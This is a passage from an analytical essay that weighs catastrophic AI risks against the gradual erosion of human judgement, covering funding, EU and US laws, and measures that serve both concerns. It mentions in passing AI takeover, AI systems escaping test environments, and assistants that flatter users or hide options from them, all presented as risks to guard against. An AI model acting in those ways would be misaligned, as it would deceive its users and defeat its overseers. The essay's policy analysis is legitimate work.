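Someone who thinks extinction would be far worse than any impoverished way of life could still put gradual change first if such change makes every disaster harder to prevent, so the premise about people's capacity to respond is the most important of the five.

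Vallor told Nautilus that people won't be able to deal with the climate emergency or the weakening of democracy unless they regain confidence in human judgement. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) make a more careful version of this claim in *AI Epistemic Risks*. They identify three ways AI could make societies worse at forming accurate beliefs: persuasion, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops in which people and AI systems learn from each other's output. They write that humanity's ability to get through both AI risks and other risks may depend on how well its institutions withstand these effects. The paper's thirty authors include Kasirzadeh and Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so the premise appeals to some people who are very worried about catastrophe.

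Some invented numbers show why it could justify priority. Suppose a country faces five separate dangers over the next fifty years, such as an engineered pandemic and an AI takeover. Each has a 20% chance of becoming a crisis, and the country handles 95% of crises successfully. The chance that a given danger ends in disaster is

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01

or 1%, which makes about 5% for all five. If worse judgement cuts the success rate to 90%, the total doubles to about 10%. Preventing that decline would lower the risk by five percentage points, while completely eliminating one of the five dangers would lower it by only two.

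But if AI cuts the success rate only from 95% to 94.5%, the total rises by half a point, while eliminating one danger would lower it by a full point. The case for putting gradual change first therefore depends on how much AI lowers a society's chance of handling a crisis, which nobody has measured.

Groups can be much more reliable than their members, so evidence that individuals judge less well would not be enough to show that society does too. Suppose 1,001 citizens vote on which of two plans will stop an epidemic, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is then almost certain to be right, a result that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If reliance on AI lowers each citizen's chance to 55%, the majority is still right 99.9% of the time. At 51% it is right only about 74% of the time, and at 49% about 26%. Individual judgement could therefore decline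 a good deal with hardly any effect on a society's decisions, and then a small further decline could make those decisions unreliable.

The calculation assumes that citizens make mistakes independently. If they all follow the same assistant, they make the same mistakes, like the nine councillors who missed the same flaw, and the majority is right only as often as the assistant is. Also, a few specialists do much of the work in most crises. For example, hikers who can't read a map are in little danger as long as the rescue team can read one.

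So the premise is more convincing about institutions than about the public. *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well* describes how an institution might lose its judgement. In a British government trial with 20,000 civil servants, an AI assistant saved each of them about 26 minutes a day. Such savings tempt institutions to cut staff, and junior posts go first because AI can most easily match their output. With fewer juniors being trained, the loss may show only years later, when few people are left who know which precedent fits an unusual case or how to spot a problem in a budget.

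*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) describes "capacity dissolution", in which a document or decision remains but the ability to explain, contest or repair it fades. Switching off the AI may not reverse this. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that an organisation that removes an AI system can be left without skilled staff or confidence in its own decisions.

This sequence of events is plausible, but *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well* gives no example of a ministry that has mishandled a crisis because of it. The essay also mentions that airlines avoided the problem. They noticed that autopilots were weakening pilots' skills and now have pilots keep flying by hand.

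Elizabeth Seger of the British think tank Demos gives the best evidence that poor shared knowledge can cause or worsen a crisis. In *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (2026), she recalls that WhatsApp rumours in 2019 led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, which was solvent. After an attack in the English town of Southport in 2024, official information came slowly, and invented stories about the attacker helped to start riots. She has also said, in International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security*, that the fragmented response to COVID-19 is a bad sign for future crises.

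Seger's cases show that a crisis can escalate when people don't know what to believe, but not that using AI assistants makes this more likely. The run on Metro Bank came three years before ChatGPT, and the people of Southport lacked reliable news rather than the ability to reason about it. Her report, *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026), also draws on workshops in which thirty experts worked through four imaginary crises, including a bank run that begins with hostile disinformation and small but real thefts from accounts. Such exercises can reveal weaknesses but not how common or serious they are.

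Seger's earlier paper, *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (2023), argues that the amount of shared knowledge a society needs is rising along with the risks it faces. (GCR stands for "global catastrophic risk".) A society could therefore fall short even if its judgement didn't get worse. This is a good reason to improve people's judgement, but it doesn't show that AI assistants cause the problem.

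AI tools might even be part of the solution. *AI for Epistemics* suggests that AI could check where a claim comes from and collect the best arguments for and against it, and Yang and colleagues think it could improve people's reasoning more than any earlier tool, though not by default. If a health ministry's staff are slightly less practised but its AI system spots an outbreak two weeks sooner, the public may well be safer than before. The premise is about the net effect, so evidence that people have lost some skill isn't enough to establish it.

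A direct test would use organisations that adopt AI at different times, such as the emergency services of similar towns. Each year, every service would run one surprise exercise with its usual tools, one without them, and one in which the AI gives confident but wrong advice. Researchers would also test staff members' individual judgement. If individual scores fell and the services then did worse in the exercises, even with their tools, that would support the premise. If scores fell but the services did as well as before, the decline in individual judgement would not have made the towns less safe. No such study appears to exist.

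Supporters of the catastrophe-first view can also reply that even if people need judgement to avert disasters, they need to be alive to exercise it. Extinction would end every chance encounter, moral decision and moment of understanding, so anyone who values these things has a very strong reason to prevent it. And while weaker human agency would only make extinction more likely, extinction would certainly end human agency.

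The calculation with the five dangers has the same limitation, because it counts judgement only as a way to prevent disasters. It could show that the next million dollars should go to protecting people's judgement, but not that losing that judgement would be worse than extinction. A supporter who wants to claim that has to return to the question of what a way of life is worth.

Many losses of agency are also recoverable. Sienicki and Sienicki separate how much influence people have at a given moment from the chance that they will keep or regain it. A court that relies on AI for every judgment has very little influence over its own rulings, but it has a good chance of regaining that influence if it could hire and train human clerks next year.

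## What each view implies for research, law and public money

People who rank the risks differently could still support each other's work, unless attention to one risk takes attention away from the other. Many critics of the extinction debate think it does. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as disinformation. *Big bang, low bar* disagrees with the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

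These critics mostly want more attention for present harms. But if they are right, gradual change probably loses attention too, since it had less to begin with.

### What people worry about

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of the claim on 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about harms AI already does or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

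The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, readers of these headlines thought AI slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The drop did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

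*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. Participants could rate every danger as highly as they liked, so the experiments could not detect the trade-off an editor faces when there is room for only one story about AI. The experiments also covered harms such as bias and misinformation, not slow changes in habit and judgement, so whether talk of extinction distracts people from those changes remains untested.

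Worrying about something is also different from acting on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, covering six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Participants saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Even among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked only fourth.

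Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign groups and believe the existential risk is real. They think people resist messages about it because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate to something nobody has experienced. The test did not examine these explanations. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording mattered a lot. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the overall result for the mental-health theme. That message is close to the existential drift that Nielsen and Osler describe, so slow changes in perception may be as hard to campaign on as extinction.

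The campaigners hope that worry about jobs and children will create demand for laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This might work, because politicians who hear from angry parents will take more interest in AI generally. But parents who want chatbots to stop flirting with teenagers will be satisfied with a law against that, which will do nothing about engineered viruses. People in focus groups also cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw their own job as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

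Extinction is not AI researchers' top worry either. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a University College London survey that asked researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. The table gives a selection from the 3,718 answers.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
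| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Overuse | 3.3% |
| Uncritical use | 3.0% |
| Deskilling | 2.3% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

These results give little support to either view, but they are also weak evidence against both. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, the median in the survey by Grace and colleagues, may still answer "misuse" because she considers it more likely. "Malicious use" could mean a forged invoice or a pandemic, and few respondents gave specific cases. Karanam also coded most of the answers by hand, so the shares depend partly on one person's judgement.

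### Where the money goes

The largest funder of work on AI catastrophes is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone.

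Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders, whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion. Some of that money is counted twice, because funders give to one another, and many of the figures are estimates. They include $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of the AI grants it said it was finalising in June. The total also includes some funding for work on other problems, such as AI's effect on young people.

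Funding for work on how AI affects everyday life is much smaller. In MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security. Their joint fund made its first grants in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $8 million for twelve organisations and $10 million set aside for later applicants. Much of this money pays for work on present harms, such as violations of workers' rights.

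Groundwork is the programme that most closely matches the reconfiguration-first view. Young Futures (2026) launched it with $15 million over three years to protect young people's critical thinking, persistence and independence in the United States and Britain. That is $5 million a year, about 0.5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

The real gap is probably smaller, because universities and education ministries also pay for studies of how AI affects learning, and nobody has added up that spending. But AI companies and governments also spend their own money on preventing catastrophes.

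Müller and Spielkamp think worries about extinction attract "outsized resources". Even a very large funding gap would not show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on slow changes or present harms. Coefficient Giving also funds work on global health and farm animals, so without its AI programme the money might have gone to malaria nets.

Müller and Spielkamp also argue that the two kinds of work could in theory help each other, but not while one side lets future generations outweigh every present concern. This is a fair criticism of anyone who gives future generations that much weight. Coefficient Giving evidently doesn't, since it is also significantly increasing its spending on global health and farm animals this year.

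### Whether legislators get distracted

Legislators' time is harder to expand than charitable budgets. Swoboda and colleagues describe the political version of the distraction argument, which holds that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harm AI does today. It supposedly does this by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy discussions, helping companies steer debate towards the future, and leading politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.

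They doubt most of the steps. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and it also explains why more people began to worry about extinction. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have also dominated policy discussions, usually while playing down the risks. Politicians have also addressed present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

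One member of the team works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so critics may suspect bias. But the paper concedes that there may be some trade-off. For example, a regulator worried about discrimination might require developers to remove prejudice from their training data, which someone worried about an AI takeover might consider useless.

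California's later record also suggests that a legislature can address both kinds of risk. In autumn 2025, Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks and another on companion chatbots within about two weeks of each other. But nobody knows what else the state's legislators would have passed if they had not spent two years arguing about frontier models. There is therefore little evidence that attention to catastrophic risks reduces public concern about other risks, and it remains unproven that it diverts money and lawmaking from them.

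### The next dollar

A donor who wants to do the most good can ask what an extra dollar would achieve. Charities and foundations often break this question down into *importance* (how much good it would do to solve the problem), *tractability* (how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve) and *neglectedness* (how large a percentage increase one more dollar would be). Multiplying the three gives

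good per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness favours funding work on gradual change, since another $5 million would double Groundwork's annual budget but add only half a percent to $1 billion. But a problem can be neglected because nobody knows how to solve it, and then extra money may achieve very little.

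Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foundation can afford only one of two programmes. The first would improve the monitoring of AI agents and so cut the risk of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. Counting only people alive today, it would save an expected

0.00001 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000 lives

The second would redesign the AI assistants that schools use. It has a 10% chance of sparing 50 million people a loss worth 1% of a life each, so its expected benefit is equivalent to

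0.10 × 50,000,000 × 0.01 = 50,000 lives

On these figures the foundation should choose monitoring, but the ranking is sensitive to the value placed on the loss. The school programme comes out ahead if the loss is worth more than 1.6% of a life, and at 5% its benefit equals saving 250,000 lives. The right percentage depends on what people would lose and how much it matters to make up one's own mind.

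Counting future generations can make monitoring the better choice again, but only if extinction is more permanent than the slow loss. With Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 saves an expected 100 billion lives, a far greater benefit than the school programme could bring to 50 million people. This assumes that those people's grandchildren would recover what they had lost. If the same share of every later generation suffered the same loss, the benefit of the school programme would grow by the same factor as that of monitoring, and at 5% the programme would again be the better choice.

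The comparison also depends on when dangerous AI systems arrive. If there is a 60% chance that they will arrive before the monitoring is ready, the expected benefit of monitoring falls to 32,000 lives, and the school programme is the better choice even at the original 1%. If they are forty years away, it may be better to wait until researchers know what to monitor. The case for monitoring is strongest when the danger is close but there is still time to prepare. Short timelines also weaken the case for the school programme, because a loss that takes twenty years to develop matters less if AI transforms society in three.

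Coefficient Giving thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within the next few years, and cites this as a reason to spend quickly. It has a team that plans for that case. But it considers most of its work worth doing even if such AI takes much longer, which is a sensible hedge against being wrong about the date.

No one could check afterwards whether the monitoring had cut the risk by one in 100,000. Halving that guess would put the school programme first, so Müller and Spielkamp's complaint about false precision matters in practice. A foundation with enough money could fund both programmes, and would have good reason to if the first few million dollars in each field achieve the most.

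### What researchers would study

On the catastrophe-first view, the most urgent research is on how to control AI systems and improve society's defences before the systems become more dangerous. Coefficient Giving has made its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, to Resolution, a new organisation that will work on alignment. It has also approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems.

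Its spending on biosecurity, more than $150 million so far in 2026, is easier to justify to sceptics. Better masks and earlier detection of outbreaks would save lives whether a pandemic came from an AI-assisted terrorist, a laboratory accident or an infected animal.

Under the reconfiguration-first view, studies need to last years rather than weeks. Researchers could randomly assign people to an assistant that gives answers or to one that makes them try first, then test them every year without AI. At an assumed $1,000 per person per year, following 2,000 people for five years would cost $10 million, about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Participants might drop out or secretly use another assistant, so the study would also need records of what they actually did.

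Supporters of the catastrophe-first view have reason to help pay for such a study. If it showed that the loss in the school example was 0.1% of a life rather than 1%, they could put monitoring first with more confidence. If the loss was 5%, they would at least know that their ranking depended on future generations.

### Laws for frontier developers

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to assess severe risks before release, take steps to reduce them and report serious incidents. They must always examine the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale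 cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The last of these overlaps with the concerns of the reconfiguration-first view.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. SB 315 in Illinois is also aimed at frontier developers. California's 2025 law, SB 53, closely follows the catastrophe-first view. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far below the tenth of humanity that Grey and Segerie use, but the single-incident requirement excludes slow changes, however many people they affect.

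These laws mostly require developers to look for dangers, explain their precautions and report what goes wrong. None limits how capable a model may be, so they offer little protection against a first failure too severe to recover from.

### Laws on everyday effects

Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

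This ban covers some harmful persuasion but hardly any mediation. It would probably apply to a chatbot that tricked a confused widower into giving away his savings. It would not apply to the assistants in the twenty-year case or the assistant that listed only hotels with online booking, because they deceive nobody.

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. New York requires their operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users, at least every three hours of continuous conversation, that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243 has similar rules on suicide and requires operators to remind minors regularly to take a break.

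The rules on suicide deal with a grave and immediate danger. Reminding users every three hours that they are talking to a machine may achieve less. Cheng and colleagues found that a reply influenced people just as much when they thought an AI system had written it. A lonely teenager also usually knows that her companion is a machine, and reminding her doesn't give her anyone else to talk to.

China has gone further, with rules on human-like AI services that took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft published by the country's internet regulator in December 2025 prohibited companies from designing services with the goal of replacing users' social lives or making users dependent, and required them to prompt users to take a break after two hours. Few other rules anywhere treat dependence as a problem even when the user is satisfied and has suffered no other harm. But the draft also called for training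 data to conform to "core socialist values". A government with the power to decide which relationships with a machine are unhealthy can use that power to decide what people should think, which threatens their autonomy more directly than dependence does.

The two groups of laws also apply to different companies. A small firm can build a companion chatbot on a cheap model far below the thresholds for frontier developers, while a very dangerous model might never have public users. Kasirzadeh's idea of tiered oversight would fit this division better than a single regulator with one list of risks.

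### Measures that serve both views

Some measures would appeal to supporters of either view, though usually for different reasons.

| Measure | Use against catastrophes | Use against slow losses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Finding dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Finding flattery, or options that an assistant hides |
| Incident reporting | Learning from near misses | Spotting severe cases, such as delusions |
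| Usage data for researchers | Detecting patterns of misuse | Tracking how people's reliance changes over the years |
| Real human review | Stopping an agent's harmful action | Keeping people in practice at judging |

Audits serve both views only if they look for both kinds of problem. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between frontier AI laboratories, according to Manifund. The inspectors would look for security risks, such as AI systems escaping from test environments, but could miss whether a model makes its users worse at deciding things for themselves.

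Incident reporting would miss most gradual change, so regulators could add a yearly report on trends, such as how many users ask for a decision rather than an explanation, and how often users return with the same kind of question. Researchers could use these figures to decide what to investigate, though the figures would not prove that anyone had lost an ability.

Giving researchers access to usage data is probably the most useful measure for the reconfiguration-first view, which suffers most from a lack of long-term evidence. Anthropic let outside institutions design studies of conversations with Claude but still ran the analysis itself. A law could give accredited researchers similar access to every large assistant, so that they could study the same questions at each company. Conversations with assistants contain medical worries and family quarrels, so researchers should normally see summaries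 and statistics. They should link one person's conversations over time only with that person's consent.

Human review helps only if the reviewer has the time, knowledge and authority to disagree. From December 2027, the AI Act will require effective human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants. A firm could formally comply with such a rule by having a clerk click "approve" 400 times a day. To keep screeners alert, airport software sometimes adds an image of a fake weapon to the X-ray of a bag, which gives them practice and shows supervisors what each screener misses. A bank could similarly add deliberate errors to the loan decisions its staff review, and a software company could add them to code written by an AI agent.

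Other measures mainly address one view's concerns. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder to build a virus but doesn't affect how anyone uses an AI assistant. Jaan Tallinn, who funds much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving, wants speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI, which are also mainly defences against catastrophe. The reconfiguration-first view supports lessons and exams without AI, time for junior staff to practise at work, and a right to reach a person by phone. These could protect people's skills and choices, but they wouldn't stop an AI agent from breaking into a power company.

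### Where the two views conflict

The two views conflict most clearly over whether to pause frontier training. A pause would delay more dangerous models, possibly long enough for safeguards to catch up. But existing assistants would stay in use, and the twenty-year case doesn't depend on anything more advanced. People could still use ChatGPT to write their letters during OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face attack. A long pause might make matters worse for users if companies that couldn't compete by building smarter models tried to make their existing ones harder to stop using.

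Supporters of the reconfiguration-first view could still welcome a pause, because schools and employers would have longer to adapt before the next model arrived. But they would also want rules on existing products, and campaigners with limited influence might have to choose between demanding a pause and demanding those rules.

The two views also have opposite implications for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Humanity AI (2026) gives priority to applicants who use open models, in a call for projects that let communities shape AI on their own terms. This makes sense on the reconfiguration-first view, because people in a town with several locally adapted assistants are less likely to all overlook the same things than people who all use the same product. On the catastrophe-first view, a very capable open model is alarming, since a hostile user can remove its safeguards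 and no one can recall the copies. A compromise would be to encourage open models up to some level of dangerous ability and restrict them above it. The two camps would then argue about where to set that level, but tests of models' hacking and biology abilities could inform the argument.

Monitoring creates a similar problem. To catch someone planning an attack, a company has to search conversations for signs of abuse, and the search works best if it covers everyone. But people who know that software is examining their conversations may avoid asking about an illness, an unpopular opinion or doubts about their marriage. Companies can reduce this problem by checking closely for a few very dangerous subjects, such as making a virus more infectious, and by keeping what they find away from advertisers and employers. They can't remove it, because a biology student with an innocent question may still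 decide not to ask.
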